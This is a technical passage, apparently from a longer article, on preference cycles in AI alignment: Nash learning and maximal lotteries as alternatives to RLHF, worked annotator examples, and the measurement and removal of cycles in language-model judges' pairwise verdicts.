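The second player gets the rest, and two identical answers count as half a win each. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival:

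$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so it is a Nash equilibrium. A player can always get exactly one half by copying the opponent, so no policy can guarantee more. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees one half, which means that people, on average, never prefer a rival policy to it.

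Social choice theorists had already studied this solution. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984, under the name maximal lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over options. A lottery *p* is maximal if

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,m(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q,$$

where *m*(*y*, *y′*) is the margin of *y* over *y′*, with a minus sign if *y* loses. The payoff in the game rises in step with the expected margin, so the two definitions pick the same policies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves this and shows that it still holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided they then choose at random.

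### The mixture for the 100 annotators

Suppose a model gives the three answers with probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub>. A rival that always gives A has an expected margin of 30*p*<sub>B</sub> − 20*p*<sub>C</sub> against it. For a rival that always gives B the figure is 50*p*<sub>C</sub> − 30*p*<sub>A</sub>, and for C it is 20*p*<sub>A</sub> − 50*p*<sub>B</sub>. All three are zero when

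$$p_A : p_B : p_C = 50 : 20 : 30.$$

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 50 per cent because B beats C by 50, B gets 20 per cent because C beats A by 20, and C gets 30 per cent because A beats B by 30. The following table checks the result by counting how many of the 100 annotators, on average, prefer each rival to the mixture:

| Rival | When the mixture gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Total |
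|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.2 × 65 = 13 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 50 |
| Always B | 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 | 50 |
| Always C | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 50 |

No answer does better than an even split, so no mixture of answers does either. Every other way of choosing loses to some rival:

| Method | A | B | C | Most dangerous rival | Share preferring the rival |
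|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 0% | 0% | C | 60% |
| Reward model, almost no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | A | 65% |
| First choice of a random annotator | 40% | 35% | 25% | A | 53% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | None | 50% |

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. When three annotators switched from accuracy to brevity, the ranked pairs winner changed from A to B. The same switch changes the maximal lottery's probabilities only from 50, 20 and 30 per cent to 50, 26 and 24 per cent.

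### When the equilibrium is a single answer

A cycle leads to a mixture only if there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair of answers ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that this answer is then the only equilibrium. Always giving the same answer is an equilibrium only if no other answer beats it, and without ties such an answer is a Condorcet winner. When there is a Condorcet winner, a policy that sometimes gives another answer loses on average to one that always gives the winner.

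Their earlier four-answer example, with an unbeaten answer above a cycle, illustrates the difference. The unbeaten answer, W, beats X with 53 per cent, Y with 52 and Z with 51. In the cycle, X beats Y with 51 per cent, Y beats Z with 51, and Z beats X with 54. Without W, the model at equilibrium would give Y two thirds of the time and X and Z one sixth each. With W available, it gives W every time, although nearly half the population prefers each of the others to W.

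When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium contains at least three answers, but not necessarily every answer in the cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, four answers form a cycle and every pair splits two to one. The equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero. The fourth answer beats one of the three but loses to the other two, so on average 44 per cent of people prefer it to an answer drawn from the mixture.

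Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve a variety of answers. They prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, both under random rankings and under the Luce model with bounded weights. With three annotators, the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. Like their theorem on cycles, this result concerns a small group's recorded votes. If a preference model instead learned the true shares of a whole population under a Luce model with unequal weights, Nash learning would produce a single answer.

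A small change in the predicted preferences can shift the result abruptly from one answer to several. Suppose the preference model misjudges one pair in the four-answer example by two percentage points and predicts that W gets 49 per cent against Z. W, Y and Z then form a cycle, and W's probability falls from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. Z gets 50 per cent, although it loses to W in the true preferences. In close votes, such errors can change the result of any rule that follows majorities. According to Liu and colleagues, Shi and others (2025) have examined whether game-based methods still favour Condorcet winners when the preferences are noisy.

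Near-duplicates can also create a cycle. If the language model produces an exact copy of an answer, the copies share its probability. Halpern and colleagues warn that copies with the slightest differences can change the lottery. Suppose A beats C by 51 to 49 and so gets all the probability. The model then produces a variant of A that beats the original by 51 to 49 but loses to C by 51 to 49. This can happen even if only two annotators in 100 rank C between the two versions. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, and C's probability rises from zero to a third.

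### Training towards the equilibrium

For three answers, the equilibrium takes a few lines of arithmetic. A language model can produce far too many answers to list, so developers have to approach the equilibrium by training. The obvious method is self-play, where the model learns to beat its own current version. When preferences form a cycle, a model that mostly gives A can learn to give C, then B, then A again, without settling. The average of all the versions may approach the equilibrium even if no single version does, but storing many versions of a large model takes a lot of storage space.

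Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Let μ be the policy before this stage of training, π<sub>*t*</sub> the current policy, τ the weight of the penalty for moving away from μ, and η the size of the training step. Each step does two things:

1. It forms an opponent between the current and original policies, $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
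2. It raises the probability of answers that people prefer to the opponent's, $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$.

They prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After *T* steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). The proof covers a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer. A neural network can only approximate these steps.

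For their experiment, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts from a public dataset, with another language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They varied how close the opponent was to the original model, from pure self-play (0) to the original model itself (1), and compared the results with ordinary RLHF:

| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Share of comparisons won against the RLHF model |
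|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

All of these models, including the RLHF one, beat the original in at least 94 per cent of comparisons. The best of several Nash variants did clearly better than RLHF, but self-play did slightly worse. Munos and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their method is superior. They didn't tune the methods thoroughly, and the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality. A higher win rate also doesn't show that the training handled cycles well, since the experiment didn't check whether the preferences contained any.

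*Jackpot!* tested cycles directly in a much simpler setting, by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. The paper used 2,048 comparisons generated from invented populations to train one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method. When the population had a cycle with three equal majorities, the self-play copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always gave the same, arbitrary colour. When the Condorcet winner had a lower Borda score than another colour, the self-play copy chose the Condorcet winner and the RLHF copy chose the other colour.

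This confirms the theory under easy conditions. The self-play copy looked up the exact percentages in the dataset instead of learning a preference model. The researchers also made one tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours, so all three kept appearing throughout training. Because the majorities were equal, the test can't show whether training would find an uneven mixture such as 50, 20 and 30 per cent.

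The same paper claims that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing the least popular colour changed the RLHF copy's answer but not the self-play copy's. But that population had a Condorcet winner. In the 100 annotators' cycle, removing B raises C's probability from 30 per cent to 100 and lowers A's from 50 to zero. The condition that maximal lotteries do satisfy is that the group's preference between two lotteries depends only on the margins among the answers in them. This doesn't keep the probabilities of A and C stable when B is removed.

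### What the penalty does to the mixture

As in RLHF, developers penalise the model for moving away from its original policy. With the penalty, the game always has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

For the 100 annotators, this gives the following probabilities of A, B and C:

| τ | If the original model gave each answer equally often | If it gave A 10%, B 10% and C 80% |
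|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 9%, 12%, 79% |
| 0.1 | 44%, 32%, 24% | 14%, 37%, 49% |
| 0.01 | 51%, 21%, 28% | 46%, 25%, 29% |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly keeps the probabilities it started with. If those were equal, each answer is compared against a nearly even mixture, so the small changes follow the Borda order and put B slightly ahead. The result is close to the maximal lottery only when the penalty is very weak. A developer who sees a model giving several answers therefore can't assume that the annotators' disagreement is the reason.

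Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee that still holds with the penalty. It assumes that annotators have utilities on a common scale and choose between answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula, in which the number η measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more. For large η, the best possible average utility is then at worst about η/2 times what the maximal lottery achieves. No other rule that uses only anonymous pairwise comparisons can guarantee a meaningfully better ratio. With the penalty, the same bound holds relative to policies that stay at least as close to the original model. This is a reason to use maximal lotteries even for someone who doesn't value randomness for its own sake, though the guaranteed share of the best possible utility is small when annotators are reliable.

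### Whether to randomise

The mixture gives C 30 per cent of the time, more often than B, although three quarters of the annotators prefer B to C. C gets this share because it is the only answer that beats A. The developer could please those who prefer B by replacing C with B, but the same reasoning would then replace B with A, and A with C, until the model gave only C. A user who receives C still gets an answer that most people consider worse than B.

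More seriously, an answer can gain probability by losing support. If two annotators who rank the answers A, B, C move A below B, A's margin over B falls from 30 to 26. This reduces C's share of the mixture, and A's probability rises from 50 to 52 per cent. Ranked pairs satisfies monotonicity, so losing support can't help an answer win. Maximal lotteries also give annotators a reason to lie. If 14 of the 40 who judge by accuracy claimed to prefer B to A, the mixture would be 69 per cent A, 28 per cent B and 3 per cent C, which is much better for all 40. However, *Jackpot!* notes that maximal lotteries satisfy a form of the participation criterion, which ranked pairs fails.

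The mixture does not share the model's answers very fairly between groups that disagree. The brevity group makes up 35 per cent of the annotators, but its favourite, B, gets only 20 per cent, while the smaller friendliness group's favourite gets 30. Because all the annotators' rankings are rotations of one another, each answer's probability is 100 per cent minus twice the share of annotators who rank it in the middle. B gets the least because 40 annotators rank it in the middle. The lottery protects against majorities that would prefer something else, and it gives minorities a share only when there is a cycle, so when there are only two answers, a majority of 51 to 49 gets everything.

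A developer who wants proportional shares could use the first choice of a random annotator, which gives 40, 35 and 25 per cent. *Jackpot!* suggests that a language model does something similar before any training on preferences, since it imitates the people who wrote its training text, giving more weight to those who wrote more. Halpern and colleagues describe a related approach that fits several reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares, then picks one at random for each answer. For the 100 annotators, three reward models with weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent would reproduce every vote.

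All of these methods give different people different answers to the same question. Language models often do this already, because developers usually set them to pick at random among likely words. Variety does little harm when the answers differ mainly in style, and for questions of opinion, Liu and colleagues argue that always giving the most popular answer suppresses minority views. Variety is harder to defend when two neighbours ask how the town should spend its surplus and one is told to repair the roads while the other is told to cut taxes. Neither of them asked for a random choice. The maximal lottery's guarantee also holds only before the draw. Once the model has given one answer from the cycle, a majority prefers another.

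If the cycle exists because people judge by different standards, the developer may not need one policy for everyone. With data on whether each user cares most about accuracy, brevity or friendliness, a model could give each of the 100 annotators their first choice. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that infer such preferences from a few comparisons per user, and caution that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe. Personalisation also doesn't work when the group needs a common answer, such as a single set of rules for how the model should treat everyone.

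## Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, a language model, rather than people, judged the summaries. Developers now often use such model judges, because a model can compare thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or, if its instructions allow, declares a tie. Training on these verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The verdicts often form cycles, but many of these are not Condorcet cycles, because the verdicts may not come from a group.

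### Three causes of the same graph

A cycle of arrows from A to B to C and back to A can have three causes. A single judge may contradict itself, which none of the 100 annotators did. Several judges may each be consistent but still form a cyclic majority, as the annotators did. Or the cycle may arise by chance, from asking too few judges or from asking one unreliable judge only once about each pair.

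Such accidents are common. If 60 per cent of a population prefers A to B, a random panel of nine has a majority the other way about 27 per cent of the time. Suppose that 60 per cent also prefer B to C and A to C, so the population has no cycle, and that a separate panel decides each pair. If *P* is the chance that a panel agrees with the population, the chance of a cycle is

$$P^2(1-P)+P(1-P)^2=P(1-P).$$

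The first term is for cycles with one wrong majority and the second for cycles with two. The following table compares this population with one that splits like the 100 annotators:

| People asked about each pair | Wrong majority on A and B | Cycle, if the population has none | Cycle, if the population splits like the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 33% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 58% |
| 25 | 15% | 13% | 79% |
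| 101 | 2% | 2% | 98% |

(The second column also refers to the population without a cycle.)

The two populations look much alike with one person per pair but are easy to tell apart with 101. Accidental cycles are rarer when the same people rank all three answers, because each ranking is transitive. But a model judge usually judges each pair separately, with no record of its other verdicts, so its verdicts need not be consistent.

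### How often the verdicts form cycles

Published rates range from about 5 to 68 per cent, partly because the studies count different things. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used two Llama 3 models to compare answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They counted cases in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, which may include ties between A and C. (They also name a second dataset, HelpSteer2, but give rates only for UltraFeedback.)

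*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles among four answers, and *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for them among ten. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected seven models' answers to open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval set and measured the share of answers in a cyclic group, where a chain of arrows leads from each answer to every other.

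| Judge | Answers compared | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3, from UltraFeedback | Samples where A over C fails | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3, from UltraFeedback | Samples where A over C fails | 7.6% |
| Average of several, including GPT-5 | 4, from RewardBench 2 | Sets with a cycle | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10 solutions to a maths problem | Sets with a cycle | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 10 solutions to a programming problem | Sets with a cycle | 64% |
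| Qwen2.5-Max | 7, from AlpacaEval | Answers in a cyclic group | 68% |

The number of answers in each set could account for much of the difference between 4.9 and 64 per cent. If each verdict independently has a 97 per cent chance of agreeing with one fixed order, cycles will occur in 3 per cent of sets of three answers, 9 per cent of sets of four and 66 per cent of sets of ten. So a judge whose verdicts are nearly always consistent could produce GPT-4o's 64 per cent. That figure could also come from a few pairs of equally good programs, between which the judge has to choose arbitrarily.

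The 68 per cent is also high because of how Yu and colleagues treated ties. They asked for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. They drew each tie as an arrow in both directions, so if A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the arrow from C to A completes a cycle. These verdicts violate transitivity, but the judge never preferred C to A in both orders.

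This treatment of ties also affects comparisons between prompts. Yu and colleagues report more intransitivity when the instructions allow ties. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who draw no arrow for a tie, found the opposite for a prompt that told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt. That prompt produced cycles in 2.3 per cent of sets, compared with 5.7 to 6.7 per cent for three others. It also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8 per cent against 82.0 to 85.7, because a tie counts as a failure to pick the answer people preferred. Across the four prompts, the more accurate ones had more cycles. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate because it often declares ties rather than because it judges well.

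### Asking for scores or whole rankings

A developer can avoid cycles within one judge's verdicts by asking for a score for each answer, since scores are always transitive. Scores also seem harder to manipulate. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answer a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content, pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for scores. Judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93 per cent of pairs designed to be equally good, but called only 2 to 7 per cent of them ties when comparing the answers directly. Forced choices between equally good answers are a likely source of cycles. If a judge chooses at random within each pair of three equally good answers, a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

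Asking for a complete ranking of several answers also prevents cycles but brings back the problem of irrelevant alternatives. Tripathi and colleagues had the judges rank answers A and B together with a third, then replaced the third with another. This reversed the order of A and B in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. The test didn't measure how often the order changes when a judge ranks the same three answers twice, so some of these reversals may be noise.

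### When the voters are metrics

Some cycles arise without any judge making a mistake. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the metrics in a benchmark as voters and the tested models as options. Their data come from HELM's version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. It records how accurate each model is, how long it takes and how much text it produces. On formal logic, three models now long out of date formed a cycle:

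| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. As with Ines, Omar and Ruth, the three rankings are rotations of one another and every majority is 2 to 1, so ranked pairs can't choose a winner without a tie-break. More measurements might change a close result, but they wouldn't remove the conflict between speed and accuracy.

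Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that most comparisons are cyclic. The benchmark's 23 models form 1,771 sets of three, so even one set of three metrics that ranked the models at random would produce about 98 cycles. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out cycles.

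A single judge's criteria can conflict in the same way. One prompt in *Taming the Judge* lists five criteria, with weights from 30 per cent for factual accuracy down to 10 per cent for dealing with ambiguity. If the judge gives each criterion's full weight to whichever answer is better on it, each verdict is in effect a weighted vote among the criteria. The verdicts can then form a cycle even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly.

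### Combining several judges

One response to inconsistent judges is to use more of them. Hu and colleagues do this in a method called PGED (GED in an earlier version), which has three steps:

1. Several judges compare every pair of answers. The weight of each arrow is the total preference for the winner over the loser, summed over the judges.
2. The method removes arrows with the smallest possible total weight until no cycle is left, which is Kemeny's rule. In practice it uses a fast approximation.
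3. It ranks each answer by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

They tested the method by having it choose among ten answers from Qwen2-72B. Without cycle removal, three small judges averaged 52.0 to 52.7 across five benchmarks when each worked alone, and 54.9 when they worked together. Removing cycles raised the joint score to 56.1, so adding judges helped more than removing cycles. The larger Qwen2-72B, as the only judge, scored 53.1, or 55.0 with cycles removed.

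Hu and colleagues also prove that enough judges will almost certainly recover the correct order, assuming that one exists and that each judge independently reverses any part of it with a probability below one half. Both assumptions are doubtful. Judges trained on similar text may share a bias toward long or confident answers, and adding more of them won't correct it. If judges disagree as the 100 annotators do, a larger panel will produce the same cycle.

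### Removing cycles before reinforcement learning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove cycles during training. They first called their method Deconflicted Graph Rewards, then renamed it TCR in a later version of the paper, *Voting with the Graph*. For each prompt, the model in training writes several answers and a judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow. The method then removes the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle. The first version describes an exhaustive search for up to ten answers and the same approximation as PGED for larger sets. The later version uses that approximation in practice.

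An answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Before updating the model, training subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose a judge's verdicts match the majorities in the earlier example where the 100 annotators also saw D, a weaker version of B. Removing C over A is enough to break all three cycles:

| Answer | Wins minus losses before | Wins minus losses after | Final reward before | Final reward after |
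|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.63 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −1.00 | −1.26 |

The removal puts A ahead of B and D ahead of C, the same order that ranked pairs gives. But if the judge compares only A, B and C, removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle, and which answer gets the highest reward depends on which arrow is removed. Without the removal, all three answers would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

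In the experiments, Qwen3-32B judged answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained two smaller models and compared the method with four other rewards: a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, a ranking of the whole group, the share of comparisons won, and Elo, a rating system from chess. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and on WritingBench:

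| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B model | WritingBench, 14B model | Arena-Hard, 8B model | WritingBench, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0 | 7.95 | 49.0 | 7.66 |
| Score for each answer | 48.5 | 8.18 | 50.0 | 7.89 |
| Ranking of the group | 49.7 | 8.26 | 50.8 | 8.08 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.4 | 8.40 | 51.8 | 8.37 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 8.39 | 51.1 | 8.20 |
| Cycles removed | 52.7 | 8.42 | 52.3 | 8.32 |

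The method came first in three of the four columns, but its lead was small. These figures are the best scores from any point in two training runs, so they partly reflect luck. In the later version, the 14B model scores 52.9 ± 1.1 on Arena-Hard with cycles removed, 52.0 ± 1.1 with Elo and 51.6 ± 1.0 with the share of comparisons won, so the ranges overlap. If ties count as half a win, the share of comparisons won gives the same final rewards as the new method on every prompt without a cycle, so any real advantage the new method has over it must come from prompts with cycles.

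How the method breaks cycles may also matter. In a separate test with the 14B model, removing as few arrows as possible to break the cycles gave 52.7 on Arena-Hard, while removing random arrows from cycles until no cycles were left gave 51.6. Removing no arrows gave 51.2, and reversing random arrows gave 51.0.

### The most arrows or the strongest

Slater's rule removes the fewest arrows. Ranked pairs may remove more arrows to keep stronger ones. In the altered four-option profile, it removed majorities of 10 and 4 to keep one of 12.

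If one judge compares each pair once, every arrow has the same strength, so ranked pairs would depend entirely on its tie-break. Keeping as many arrows as possible is a sensible aim with such data. But with several judges or repeated verdicts, counting arrows treats a 51 to 49 result the same as a 95 to 5 result, although the first is much more likely to be due to chance. Ranked pairs or Kemeny's rule would take the margins into account.

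### Whether the cycles are errors

Removing arrows improves the reward only if the removed verdicts are mostly wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 8 to 12 answers in a known true order and verdicts that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Of the arrows their method removed, 85 per cent were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all arrows. Errors were the only possible cause of cycles in the simulation, so this shows that the method can find errors when they cause cycles, but not that they cause the cycles in model judges' verdicts.

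Even when every cycle comes from error, a small set of answers gives the method little information about which verdicts are wrong. If three answers have a true order and each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, nine in ten cycles contain one wrong verdict and the rest contain two. Nothing in the cycle indicates which verdicts are wrong, so removing one at random discards a correct verdict 63 per cent of the time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker for three answers and prefer at least eight, although in their tests of group size they report training only with four to seven. They also concede that answers with different strengths can produce real cycles, in which case the method may discard valid preferences.

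The experiments with real judges give mixed evidence that removing cycles helps most where there is a right answer. Removing them from a single judge's verdicts improved Hu and colleagues' scores by 1.5 to 7.9 points on programming problems, where a program either works or doesn't, and by 0.1 to 2.2 points on the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval. That difference fits the idea, but maths problems also have right answers, and on the two sets of them the gain was below one point in seven of eight cases and 2.8 points in the other.

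Yu and colleagues removed cycles from the data used to train a judge. They trained one copy of a small model on all of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts and a second copy only on the verdicts that passed a filter. Within each cyclic group, the filter orders the answers by number of wins and discards every verdict that doesn't fit that order. In a simple cycle of three, the answers tie with one win each, so the filter discards all three verdicts, whereas ranked pairs would keep two.

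The filter removed about a fifth of the data and reduced the average share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, while removing a random fifth had little effect. But agreement with human judgements rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. If most cycles had come from verdicts that people would call wrong, agreement would probably have risen more.

### Asking the judge again

A developer could separate noise from stable disagreement by asking each judge about each pair 100 times, with each answer shown first in half of the trials. If a cycle came from noise, at least one of its arrows should disappear or reverse as the verdicts accumulate. A pair that stays near 50 to 50 is best recorded as a tie. Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with this alternative, which requires more judgements but doesn't assume that cycles are errors.

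The repetitions have to differ. Yu and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely words, so an identical question would nearly always get the same reply. The developer would need to raise the temperature or vary the wording of the question. Even then, repetition averages out only errors that vary, so it would not remove a consistent bias, such as always favouring longer answers.

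When a cycle persists, the sizes of its majorities can show that the judge is contradicting itself. If every verdict comes from a consistent ranking, the three winning shares add up to at most 200 per cent, which is the total for the 100 annotators. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 90 of 100 trials, B to C in 88 and C to A in 85. These shares add up to 263 per cent, so the judge must be contradicting itself. If the total is 200 per cent or less, the cycle could come from either self-contradiction or a mixture of consistent rankings.

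A developer using several judges should keep each one's verdicts separate. If every judge is consistent across repetitions but the majority verdicts still form a cycle, it is a Condorcet cycle among those judges. If one judge's verdicts keep contradicting each other, the developer can ask it about accuracy, brevity and friendliness separately. If each criterion gives a consistent ranking and only the overall verdicts form a cycle, the cycle probably comes from how the judge combines the criteria. More repetitions won't fix that, and someone has to decide how much each criterion should count.
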